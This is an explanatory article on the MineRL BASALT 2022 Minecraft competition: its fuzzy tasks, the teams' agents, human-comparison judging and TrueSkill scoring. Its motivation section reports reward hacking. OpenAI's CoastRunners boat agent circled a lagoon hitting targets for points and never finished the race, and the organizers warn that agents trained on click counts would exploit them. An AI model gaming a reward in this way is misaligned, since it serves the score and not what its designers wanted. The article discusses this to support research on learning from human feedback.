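# The MineRL BASALT 2022 Competition and Its Organizers' Retrospective

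## Setting tasks that have no reward function

MineRL BASALT 2022 was a machine-learning competition in which teams built agents, programs that act on their own, for four tasks in the video game Minecraft. MineRL is the software that lets a program play the game, and BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks. 63 teams took part in the competition, which ran for four months as part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. None of the tasks came with a score, so human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one. The organizers worked out the ranking from those choices.

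The organizers included Stephanie Milani of Carnegie Mellon University, Anssi Kanervisto of Microsoft Research and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests, ran the submission site. OpenAI supplied recordings of human play and a Minecraft model that teams could build on. In March 2023, the organizers and members of several teams published a retrospective, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023). It describes the leading entries, gives the judges' ranking and suggests changes for later competitions. The winning agent did clearly better than the example agent the organizers provided, but far worse than two human players on the same tasks.

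### Why the score is hard to write

Researchers often train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a reward function gives the agent's actions a numerical score and training adjusts the agent to raise that score. This works well for Go or StarCraft, where the rules determine who has won, but badly for a task like "build a beautiful waterfall". A program can easily detect that the agent has emptied its water bucket, but the agent could earn that reward by pouring the water out at its feet. If the reward also required a long drop, a waterfall on the ugliest cliff in the area would still score as well as one on the most beautiful. It is also hard to write a reward function for building a house that suits its village, since Minecraft villages differ in style from one landscape to the next.

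Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) called such jobs fuzzy tasks in their proposal for the first competition, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. People can describe these tasks and judge the results, but it is hard to write a program that scores them.

A rough approximation may be worse than useless, because an agent trained on it exploits whatever it leaves out. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

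Shah and colleagues trace the trouble to training that treats a reward function as the final definition of good behavior in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted. They proposed giving designers more ways to convey what they want. Human feedback, as they use the term, includes any signal from people that helps train an agent, such as recorded examples, preferences between two attempts, and corrections. They ultimately hoped for AI systems that pursue people's goals even when nobody can write those goals down, which the proposal connects with the problem of value alignment.

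Researchers had usually tested methods of this kind on the same games they used for reinforcement learning, and the proposal argues that those games make the goal too obvious. In many Atari games, an agent that plays wrongly gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward signal, do well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward whatever it did still reached about a third of expert performance, because agents that stay upright tend to score well. Minecraft doesn't direct players toward a particular goal in this way. People use it to farm, fight, mine and build, and nothing in the game indicates to an agent dropped into a village that it should build a house.

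### The four tasks

Entrants had to supply a separate agent for each task. The instructions for each task were one paragraph long, and Milani and colleagues reprint them in full.

| Task | Start | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains; no items listed | Find a cave and press ESCAPE once inside. Digging down from the surface is forbidden. | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains; water bucket, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | Build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and press ESCAPE to "take a scenic picture". | 5 minutes |
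| CreateVillageAnimalPen | In or near a village; fences, fence gates, carrots, wheat seeds, wheat | Next to a house, build a pen with at least one gate, containing two or more animals of one kind and none of any other. Do not harm the village. | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | In or near a village of any type; building materials for different landscapes | Build a new house in the village's style, in a suitable place, without harming the village. Then turn slowly to show the walls and roof. | 12 minutes |

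The game advances 20 steps a second, so the time limits allow between 3,600 and 14,400 actions. The food in the pen task is for luring animals. Chickens, for instance, follow a player who holds seeds. Minecraft has no camera, so the image on the screen when the agent presses ESCAPE counts as its photograph. In 2021 the agent threw a snowball instead. Entrants in 2022 read the ESCAPE version, but the old wording still appears in the form that the 2022 judges filled in and in an appendix to *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the paper with which the organizers later released the competition's recordings and judgments.

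A scoring program could check only part of the house task. With full access to the game's records, it could check whether the agent finished in time and whether it attacked a villager or knocked a hole in somebody's wall. It could also check whether the new blocks are of kinds found in neighboring houses, but a heap of the right blocks would pass that test. Even the ban on harm requires some interpretation, since the instructions allow the agent to reshape the ground to make room but forbid it to damage farms.

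A person has to judge the rest. Judges used a form, which the BEDD paper reproduces, to say which structure seemed most like a house, which better matched the style of the village, which stood in the better location and which looked better. A program that scored style by similarity to the existing houses would give an exact copy the highest score, but the organizers had told entrants that they did not want an exact copy and were more interested in slight deviations within the same style.

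The organizers still recommend crude measures for monitoring training. In BEDD, they counted right mouse clicks as a stand-in for blocks placed and found around 180 in a typical human house-building session, so an agent that clicks twice has probably not built a house. They warn against training directly on such counts because they are easy to exploit. As in CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for clicking would learn to click, whether or not it built a house.

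### Learning from recordings

Instead of a reward function, entrants mainly got demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task. These recordings store the screen image and the keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. Twenty contractors, paid 20 dollars an hour, and three of the organizers made them between April and July 2022, following almost the same instructions as the entrants. The BEDD paper reports a 95 percent success rate, but it uses a lenient test that counts any attempt the player ended themselves without dying or running out of time. A cave search that one player quit in under two seconds, probably by a misclick, would count as a success.

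The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains an agent to predict the action that the human took in each situation. Write $o_1, \dots, o_t$ for the images up to moment $t$, $a_t$ for the action the person took then, and $\pi$ for the probability that the model assigns to that action. Training adjusts the model to minimize

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

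The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the actions the person took. To play, the model repeatedly takes the screen image as input and picks an action according to its predictions, and neither training nor play uses a reward.

The weakness of behavioral cloning is that it gives every moment equal weight, however little it matters to the task. The organizers' example agent in 2021 used this method, and according to AIcrowd's page for that year's competition, it did not seem to realize it should create a waterfall. Most of a waterfall demonstration is spent walking through hills. In the 2022 recordings, the average demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or nearly 1,700 images, and the click that empties the bucket takes up very few of them. A model can predict almost all of the player's actions correctly and never pour the water. The 2021 agent also had no memory, so it had difficulty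 telling whether a waterfall in view was its own or a natural one.

More data helps, but contractors are expensive. The internet holds a vast amount of Minecraft video, but it lacks the record of key presses that behavioral cloning needs. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI inferred the missing actions in 2022. They paid contractors to play while software logged their actions, and used about 2,000 hours of this data to train a model to infer a player's action from the images before and after it. This is much easier than predicting an action in advance. If the view swings left in the next image, the player moved the mouse left, whereas predicting the swing requires some idea of what the player is trying to do. The model identified about 91 percent of key presses correctly on recordings that it had not trained on. The researchers then used it to label some 70,000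 hours of online video with actions, and trained a large model on the result by ordinary behavioral cloning. The training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

The resulting model, also called VPT, could walk over rough ground, swim, fell trees, hunt animals and find villages. It was still a weak player, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, against 5.44 for the contractors. But entrants could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a particular task. OpenAI had already fine-tuned it on recordings of people building simple houses from scratch. According to OpenAI's announcement of VPT, the fine-tuned model sometimes did some rudimentary shelter building. For BASALT 2022, the organizers fine-tuned VPT by behavioral cloning on the demonstrations for each task and gave the result to all teams as the baseline.

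### What had changed since 2021

VPT changed the problem entrants faced. In 2021, most teams failed even at FindCave, which the organizers had meant to be the easy task. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the best agents still found caves far less often than people do. A year later, teams started with an agent that could already get around. According to Milani and colleagues, all the 2022 entries could navigate the world, and they differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

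The controls had become harder. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a new version of the simulator that gave agents roughly the same interface as a human player. In the old version, an agent could craft an item with a single command. Now it had to open the inventory and move items with the mouse. According to MineRL's release notes, the agent by default saw only the screen, at 640 by 360 pixels instead of 64 by 64, and no longer received a list of what it was carrying. These controls match those in VPT's training videos, but they make it hard for an agent to learn from scratch. Baker and colleagues point out that even an agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to collect one log, and they estimate that a random player would manage this once in $2^{60}$ tries.

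There were also far more demonstrations than in 2021, when each task had between 40 and 80. For 2022 the BEDD paper counts 13,928 videos, from 5,466 for caves down to 1,399 for houses. The house videos hold only 778 attempts, because the recorder cut long sessions into five-minute files, but that is still about ten times as many as the year before.

The retrospective puts the demonstrations released for the four tasks at over 600 hours, while the BEDD paper, nine months later, counts 361. The lower figure is consistent with the BEDD paper's 26 million pairs of image and action, which come to 361 hours at 20 pairs a second. Neither paper explains the difference.

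### The limits on entries

Teams could use any method, including hand-written code, within a few technical limits. Under the official rules, on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* competition page, an agent and its training code could use only the information that the supplied environments provided. They could not read the simulator's internal data, such as the distance to the nearest tree or the blocks hidden behind a hill. AIcrowd had explained the year before that such data isn't available in the real world, where an agent would have to infer it from what it sees. OpenAI also stripped the forbidden information from the demonstration files, according to its *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) code page.

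Each team could upload at most 30 megabytes of its own data and pretrained models for training. In 2021 the limit was meant to keep out pretrained models and large private datasets altogether. In 2022 the organizers provided a pretrained model, VPT, and neither it nor the 651 gigabytes of demonstrations counted towards the limit, so the limit kept teams to much the same starting material. Teams could also use other models, such as image recognizers, if these had been public on July 1, 2022, had not been trained on Minecraft data and fitted within the 30 megabytes.

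Training for all four tasks together could take no more than four days on one machine with a single Nvidia K80, already an old graphics processor. VPT had used 720 newer ones for nine days, or 6,480 processor-days. No team could have built anything like VPT within the four-day limit, so fine-tuning it was the obvious course. People could also give a program feedback while it trained, for at most ten hours across the four tasks. The organizers had reason to keep both budgets small, because they would have to repeat the finalists' training themselves, with contractors giving the feedback instead of the team. For the same reason, the rules required that anyone fluent in English be able to give the feedback after reading at most ten pages of instructions. They also warned that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well over a remote connection, which was a reason to have them compare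 videos rather than record new demonstrations.

The organizers enforced the other limits by retraining the finalists' agents. Otherwise, a team could have trained an agent for weeks on a large cluster and submitted it with modest code that had not produced it. The organizers inspected the finalists' code, removed any file above the size limit and trained the agents again from scratch on the standard machine. If a retrained agent performed significantly worse and the team had no legitimate explanation, such as an error in the retraining, the rules called for disqualification. In 2021, Shah and colleagues report, no entry failed this check, which was fairly simple to run because none of the top teams had used live feedback. In 2022, the organizers had contractors connect to the training machines to provide that feedback.

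## Building an agent: what five teams did

Milani and colleagues describe the methods of five teams, all of which built on VPT. VPT could move around the Minecraft world but could not build a pen or a village house, so each team needed a way to make it do the tasks. GoUp, which placed first, wrote much of the missing behavior by hand. UniTeam, in second place, copied it from the recordings, and voggite, in third, gave a few important clicks more weight in training. KABasalt and KAIROS, which won research prizes, set out to learn a reward from human preferences.

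### GoUp: scripts around a walking model

GoUp (called GoMiss in the retrospective's appendix), a team from the Chinese game company NetEase, noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around until it finds a target, such as a cave or a flat building site, and then does something there. Walking and recognizing things are hard to program, so the team used trained models for them. It wrote most of the rest as scripts, which are fixed sequences of key presses and mouse movements. A program called a state machine tracked which stage the agent had reached and determined what ran next.

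GoUp's animal-pen agent walks using a version of VPT that the team fine-tuned on the cave demonstrations, which mostly show people exploring. As the agent walks, two image models process the screen. YOLOv5, an object detector, identifies the kind and position of each animal in view. MobileNet, a small image classifier, checks whether the ground is flat enough for a fence. Both were public models that GoUp trained further on its own labeled images.

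Ground that looks flat may be uneven, so a script then tests the site by making the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If the ground is uneven, the agent digs or places blocks to level it. If that fails, it moves on to look for another site.

The house agent relied on scripts even more. GoUp wrote separate sequences for pillars, walls and doors, and the program used the screen image to select which one to run next. Because a fixed sequence goes wrong if the agent starts facing slightly the wrong way, the team corrected the agent's direction with the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image.

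All this took a lot of human work. Besides writing the scripts, team members labeled 25,750 images: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground (half of them counterexamples) and 1,750 for mountain tops (only 250 of which showed one). The agent still could not handle situations the programmers had not foreseen. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) went back to the competition's recordings and found that GoUp's waterfall agent could pour its water but froze if it ended up underwater.

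### UniTeam: copying the nearest recording

UniTeam, from universities in Finland, Germany and India, built an agent that looks up a moment in the demonstrations resembling its own situation and repeats what the player did next. The team did not train a model.

The team described the method in December 2022. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, first ran the demonstrations through VPT, which turns each moment into a list of 1,024 numbers. VPT also keeps a memory of the last 128 images, so the numbers reflect what has just happened as well as what is on the screen. During play, the agent encodes its own situation in the same way and searches for the stored moment at the smallest L1 distance, which is the sum of the differences between the two lists, ignoring sign:

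$$d(x, y) = \sum_i |x_i - y_i|.$$

It then copies the player's actions one by one, comparing its own situation with the recording at every step. It searches again when the distance between the two exceeds 0.35 or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds), whichever comes first.

Suppose the lists had three numbers instead of 1,024, and the agent's situation was encoded as (0.20, 0.50, 0.10). One recording contains a moment encoded as (0.25, 0.45, 0.15), at a distance of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. The nearest moment in another recording is (0.60, 0.40, 0.30), at a distance of 0.70. The agent follows the closer recording, in which the player walks forward. A second later, the player has passed a tree, but the agent has bumped into one. The recording is now at (0.30, 0.40, 0.20) and the agent at (0.50, 0.50, 0.10), so the distance has grown to 0.40 and the agent searches again. In the real agent, the distance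 averaged 0.37 just before a search of this kind and between 0.16 and 0.18 just after it.

Frequent searching lets the agent try something else when a copied action doesn't work. But the method assumes that the demonstrators handled every situation well, and it includes no planning beyond the next few seconds. The short planning horizon matters less for finding a cave than for building a house, where each block has to fit the ones already there.

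The team's later papers measured how often the agent found a cave. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) used only the first 100 of the 5,466 cave demonstrations. Its agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, while three sizes of VPT, fine-tuned on the same 100 recordings, succeeded in 15, 25 and 30 percent. An attempt counted as a success if an image classifier detected a cave for more than five continuous seconds. The researchers had disabled the ESCAPE key, so the agents did not have to recognize that they were done. Sometimes the search agent faced a cave, then turned around and walked away until a later search brought it back. The team suspected that possible enemies in the caves had affected which recordings the search picked.

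A year later, *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) reported 43.3 percent for the search agent and 23.5 to 33.4 percent for the fine-tuned models. Encoding the 100 recordings took 32 minutes, while fine-tuning took 108 to 212 minutes. This version replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one, searching again once the distance had doubled since the last search. The exact settings seem to matter little, since a much lower threshold and a limit of 32 steps also gave 43.3 percent.

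These results are good evidence for using search when demonstrations are few. They don't show that search beats fine-tuning on all 5,466 demonstrations, which Malato and colleagues expected to bring the fine-tuned models closer to the task, though with much more training time. They also don't cover the other three BASALT tasks, for which the team had no reliable automatic test of success.

### Voggite: more weight for rare actions

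Voggite improved the organizers' baseline. Running VPT is the slow part of training, so the team ran it once over all the demonstrations, stored the encodings and trained a small model on them. This let the team test ideas quickly.

Its main change was to stop giving every moment equal weight, as ordinary behavioral cloning does. Voggite gave rare actions a larger weight $w$, so that training minimized something of the form

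$$-\sum_t w(a_t)\, \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

If a recording has 1,700 moments and the player pours the water in one of them, a weight of 1,700 would make that click count about as much as all the other moments combined. This number is only an illustration, since the retrospective does not give the team's weights. Weights that are too high would presumably make the agent click when it should be walking.

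The team also noticed that some actions mark the start of a new stage. After pouring the water, for instance, a player needs to climb down the mountain and find a good view. Voggite hand-coded these "trigger" actions and how each should change the agent's behavior, such as making an agent that had started building less likely to walk forward. But a trigger takes effect whether or not the action worked, so an agent that empties its bucket in a bad spot still sets off for the viewpoint. The team hoped eventually to have the agent learn these stages by reinforcement learning.

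### Learning a reward from preferences

KAIROS and KABasalt tried to learn a reward function from human preferences, since nobody could write one by hand. People watch two clips of an agent and choose the better one, and a model learns to give higher rewards to the clips they prefer. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the agent to increase that reward.

The link between choices and rewards is usually the Bradley-Terry model. Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023), in *DIP-RL*, a follow-up by members of KAIROS, write it out. If $R(A)$ is the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the moments of clip $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

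$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Suppose the model gives one waterfall clip a total of 2 and another a total of 1. Because the difference is 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73 percent. The person only has to choose a clip, without defining what makes a waterfall beautiful or scoring it. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, in which case training pushes the two totals towards the opposite order.

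KAIROS combined this with imitation in an algorithm it called Preference-Based IQ-Learning, or PIQL. The imitation half comes from IQ-Learn, an existing method that the second-placed team of 2021 had also used. IQ-Learn trains a Q-function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect if it takes a given action now. It fits this function to the demonstrations so that the players' actions get high values. Unlike behavioral cloning, it also accounts for where each action leads.

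In PIQL, the agent plays throughout training. IQ-Learn uses recordings of its play alongside the demonstrations, and people compare the recordings in pairs to train a reward model attached to VPT. The Q-function's training objective combines a term for imitating the human players with one for earning the learned reward. Two more terms keep the agent's actions close to the demonstrated ones and limit how much it changes in one update. These are a sensible precaution because an agent can exploit flaws in a learned reward as well as in a written one.

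The judges nevertheless rated KAIROS slightly below the baseline. Milani and colleagues report no version of PIQL without the preferences, so it is unclear whether the preferences helped. One difficulty was probably the limit of ten hours of feedback for all four tasks. Split evenly, that leaves two and a half hours per task, enough for 15 comparisons if each involves watching two full five-minute attempts at a waterfall. Shorter clips allow more comparisons but show less of the task. Novoseller and colleagues also point out that each choice provides only one bit of information and that early in training people often have to choose between two poor attempts.

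KABasalt planned to train first on the demonstrations and then on people's preferences. By the end, most of what the team had working was code that connected VPT to two existing libraries, one with methods for learning from people and one with reinforcement-learning algorithms. Neither library was compatible with VPT as it stood. The retrospective reports no agent that KABasalt had trained on preferences, and the team was still adding features, including support for algorithms that can reuse old experience.

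NotYourRL, a team in the 2021 competition, had got further with preference learning. Shah and colleagues report that the team ran short of time and replaced human judges with three rules. A clip from a human demonstration always ranked above one from the agent, a clip from the agent always ranked above one of random play, and a later clip ranked above an earlier one. The reward model learned to predict these rankings with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. NotYourRL instead submitted an agent trained by imitation alone.

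The accuracy figure measures agreement with the rules rather than with a person's judgment of the task, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned the task. A model could score well by recognizing that people move the camera more smoothly than agents do, which doesn't help an agent build a pen. Shah and colleagues similarly suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained little information about the task. They expected real human feedback to work better, but NotYourRL's experiment could not test this.

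Novoseller and colleagues returned to the rule that demonstrations are always preferred to the agent's own behavior, this time on the much simpler task of chopping wood. They gave the agent 25 demonstrations, always started it in the same place and cut the 8,641 possible button combinations to 24. In its best attempts, the agent collected four logs, which was the maximum and matched the human player. On average, however, a simpler method collected 13.8 percent more logs. That method gives every demonstrated action a reward of 1 and everything the agent does a reward of 0. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that changing the reward throughout training may make learning unstable.

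### What each team took from people

The competition's title refers to fine-tuning from human feedback, which includes demonstrations as well as preferences. None of the three top-placed teams is reported to have trained on preferences.

| Team | Result | Human input | Trained on preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | First | Cave demonstrations, 25,750 labeled images, scripts | None reported |
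| UniTeam | Second, research prize | Demonstrations, copied during play | None reported |
| voggite | Third | Demonstrations, hand-coded triggers | None reported |
| KABasalt | Research prize | Demonstrations | Planned, none reported |
| KAIROS | Research prize | Demonstrations, comparisons of the agent's videos | Yes |

### Agents of 2026 on the same tasks

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues at MIT tested a new agent, Mirror, on all four tasks in worlds from the 2022 competition. Mirror uses two models. A video planner generates the next 1.6 seconds of video as it might look if a skilled player were playing. A smaller model then works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that video.

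The smaller model resembles the one OpenAI used to label online video for VPT, but it needs no recordings of human key presses. It starts untrained, tries to follow the planner's video and usually fails. Each failed attempt still records which images follow a given action, so the model can train on it. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up. Random noise in the actions lets the agent try moves it has not yet learned. The researchers trained the planner on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video and then on the BASALT demonstrations, without the recorded actions. Five hours of play inside the game were then enough for the results below.

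| Task | Mirror | Mirror with human action labels | Best of four other models, 2023–2025 | UniTeam | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 45% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

KAIROS and the behavioral-cloning baseline each found a cave 27 percent of the time and completed none of the other tasks. According to Ryu and colleagues, these agents and UniTeam's tend to drift into situations unlike any in the demonstrations, where they no longer behave sensibly.

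The test used eleven worlds, and the agents' percentages are consistent with one attempt per world, so Mirror's 36 percent would mean four waterfalls. The criteria were also looser than the competition's. An agent only had to enter a cave or ravine, and a waterfall counted if the agent had placed the water and had it in view at the end, even if the waterfall wasn't beautiful. Mirror was also counted as having taken the picture if it ran out of time.

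Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to make a waterfall from learned behavior alone. Shah and colleagues' report on the 2021 competition casts some doubt on that. It describes how the second-placed team's agent, trained purely by imitation, learned to stay near its waterfall and end the task, although the controls were easier that year.

Mirror comes close to human players on caves, but no learned agent in the comparison completed a pen or a house. Mirror's planner uses at most the last 12 seconds of play, which may be too little for a long building job, though the researchers did not test that explanation. GoUp's four-year-old scripts succeeded with two pens and ten houses out of eleven. But Ryu and colleagues define success only for caves and waterfalls, so the ten successes do not show how good those houses were.

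## Judging agents by comparing videos

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay, compared the agents' videos in BASALT 2022.

### One judgment

When a worker accepted a job, AIcrowd's site picked one of the four tasks at random. It then chose the two agents whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking. Both videos began at the same spot in the same world, so neither agent had a closer cave or a better mountain.

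According to the BEDD paper, a judge for the waterfall task read the task description and could watch examples of good attempts. The judge then marked whether each agent had created a waterfall and whether it had ended the video looking at one it had made. The judge also decided which agent moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human, answering each of these four questions with left, right, draw or not applicable.

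Finally, the judge decided which agent was better overall, or called a draw, and gave a reason of at least 100 characters. The ranking used only this overall verdict.

An agent could win a comparison without completing the task. In the waterfall task, one judge preferred an agent that "didn't finish the tasks" because the other agent couldn't even climb the mountain.

### The judges and their pay

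To qualify, workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs on Mechanical Turk and an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent. They also had to pass a short multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft, which asked, for example, which creatures can hurt a player. Passing required getting 65 percent of the checkboxes right. Someone guessing at random would get about half right, so the quiz screened out only people who knew very little about the game.

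The organizers then read the written reasons and removed 417 answers (12 percent) for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 answers from 65 workers. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, but nobody gave more than about a tenth of the total. Milani and colleagues found the written reasons very helpful for catching careless work and recommend them for future competitions.

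The judging cost $14,849, more than the $14,000 in prizes for the top three teams. The organizers paid workers $3.75 per answer, assuming each would take 15 minutes. Workers took about five minutes on average, so they earned roughly $44 an hour.

Judges spent an average of 6 minutes and 15 seconds on each pair of videos, but a single house-building attempt can last 12 minutes, which raises some doubt about how closely they watched. Some agents may have stopped early, and judges may have skipped through long stretches of wandering. Neither paper reports how often two judges agreed about the same pair, which would have been a more direct check on their reliability.

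### From verdicts to ratings

The organizers turned the verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill gives each agent an estimated skill $m$ and an uncertainty $u$. It assumes that an agent's performance varies around its true skill from one attempt to the next, and that the agent that performs better wins. If the two performances are very close, the result is a draw.

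Each verdict raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. Ignoring draws, the winner's new estimate is

$$m_{\text{winner}} + \frac{u_{\text{winner}}^2}{c}\, v\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{winner}} - m_{\text{loser}}}{c}\right), \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + u_{\text{winner}}^2 + u_{\text{loser}}^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the amount by which performance varies, normally 4.17. The function $v$ measures how surprising a result is. Its value at a point is the height of the standard bell curve there divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point, so it is small when a strong favorite wins and large when an outsider does.

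Two new agents both start at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.33. This makes $c$ 13.18 and $v(0)$ 0.80, so the winner gains $69.4 / 13.18 \times 0.80$, or about 4.2 points. The winner moves to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to about 7.2. In a rematch, each estimate moves by only 1.8 points if the same agent wins, but by 5.7 if it loses, because that result contradicts the first one.

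Draws are also informative, because they suggest that two agents are about equally good or equally bad. The default settings of the TrueSkill Python package set the chance of a draw at 10%. With these settings, a draw between two new agents leaves both ratings at 25 but cuts the uncertainty of each to 6.5.

### Combining the four tasks

Each agent had a separate TrueSkill estimate for each task. To combine them, the organizers rescaled each estimate $x$ to

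$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the agents' estimates on that task and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are. Dividing by $\sigma$ alone would give every task the same spread, even one on which all the agents were equally hopeless. The floor of 1 prevents this.

Suppose three agents attempt a cave task and a house task. Their skill estimates differ widely on the cave task, with a standard deviation of 3, but are almost the same on the house task, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

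| Agent | Caves | Houses | Total without the floor | Total with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24.9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| B | 25 | 25.1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| C | 22 | 25.0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Without the floor, B would win because it leads by 0.2 points on houses. Shah and colleagues put the typical uncertainty of a single estimate in 2021 at about 0.7, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

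The floor on the standard deviation seems to have determined who won the 2021 competition. That year's scores on the house task were all within 0.3 points of one another, while KAIROS won the waterfall task by a huge margin. If each task's published scores were divided by their actual standard deviation, KAIROS would drop from first place to fourth and the team obsidian would win.

The floor probably made no difference in 2022. The published scores have a standard deviation of about 1 on every task, which they would not have if the floor had applied. The organizers had included two expert human players and an agent that pressed keys at random, which spread the estimates out.

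### The ranking

The two humans, both members of the organizing team, played in the same worlds as the agents. The table gives normalized scores for the humans, the random agent, the baseline and the five teams whose methods the retrospective describes.

| Agent | Average | MakeWaterfall | BuildVillageHouse | FindCave | CreateVillageAnimalPen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
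| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.80 | −1.14 |

GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks. Its scripts for pouring water and placing blocks gave it an advantage there, since few of the other agents could build anything recognizable. On the cave and pen tasks together, GoUp scored 0.59 and UniTeam scored 0.58.

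The order below GoUp is less certain. UniTeam and voggite are 0.07 apart, and KAIROS is 0.04 below the baseline. Milani and colleagues plot the uncertainty of each TrueSkill estimate but report no uncertainty for the averages. In 2021, Shah and colleagues warned that a second round of judging might reorder their top three teams, who were within 0.12 of one another.

The retrospective's text misstates GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the team's four task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. GoUp ranks first by any of these figures.

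The other error makes the field look stronger than it was. The retrospective reports that 11 teams beat the baseline, but its leaderboard shows only eight. It also reports that ten teams did so in 2021, but that year's leaderboard shows seven. In both years the reported count matches the total number of teams on the leaderboard, so the organizers may have counted every listed team.

BEDD covers 13 teams, two more than the leaderboard, but those two can't account for the difference. Normalized scores average zero across all the agents included. If the organizers calculated them over all 17 agents in BEDD, the two teams missing from the leaderboard must have averaged about −0.8, so at most one of them could have beaten the baseline.

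### Did the agents improve?

Milani and colleagues report that the agents performed better than in 2021 and that the judges' draw rate fell from 80 percent that year to 28 percent for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls, and 44 percent each for pens and houses in 2022. They take the drop as support for their way of judging, but acknowledge that the change of judges may explain it.

The organizers cite the 2021 report for the 80 percent draw rate, but that report gives no draw rate. The figure may come from their own records, since several of them worked on both competitions.

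Even if the figure is right, the draw rates for 2021 and 2022 are hard to compare. A small group of contractors did the judging in 2021, and Shah and colleagues thank eight people for that work. The 65 workers in 2022 may have been more willing to pick a winner. The organizers also removed workers who gave the same answer every time, which would have lowered the draw rate if any of them had always answered "draw".

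The agents being compared had changed too. The 2021 leaderboard includes no humans and no random agent, both of which are easy to tell apart from the teams' agents. The 17 agents of 2022 form 136 possible pairs, 45 of which include a human or the random agent. If the judges had seen all pairs equally often, never called a draw in those 45, and called one 80 percent of the time in the rest, the overall draw rate would have been 54 percent. The actual rate was 37 percent. Under these assumptions, adding the humans and the random agent would alone account for more than half of the drop.

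The real pairs were not random, so this is only a rough guide. Neither paper gives the draw rate among the teams alone, but anyone could work it out from BEDD, which names both agents in every comparison.

The scores can't show whether agents improved from 2021 to 2022, because TrueSkill depends only on differences between agents. If every agent in 2022 had been twice as likely to find a cave, but the judges had still preferred the same agent in each pair, the scores would have been identical. Shah and colleagues point out that scores have no meaning apart from the group of agents compared, so GoUp's 0.73 isn't evidence that it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 the year before. The baseline's fall from −0.21 to −0.32 also doesn't mean that it got worse.

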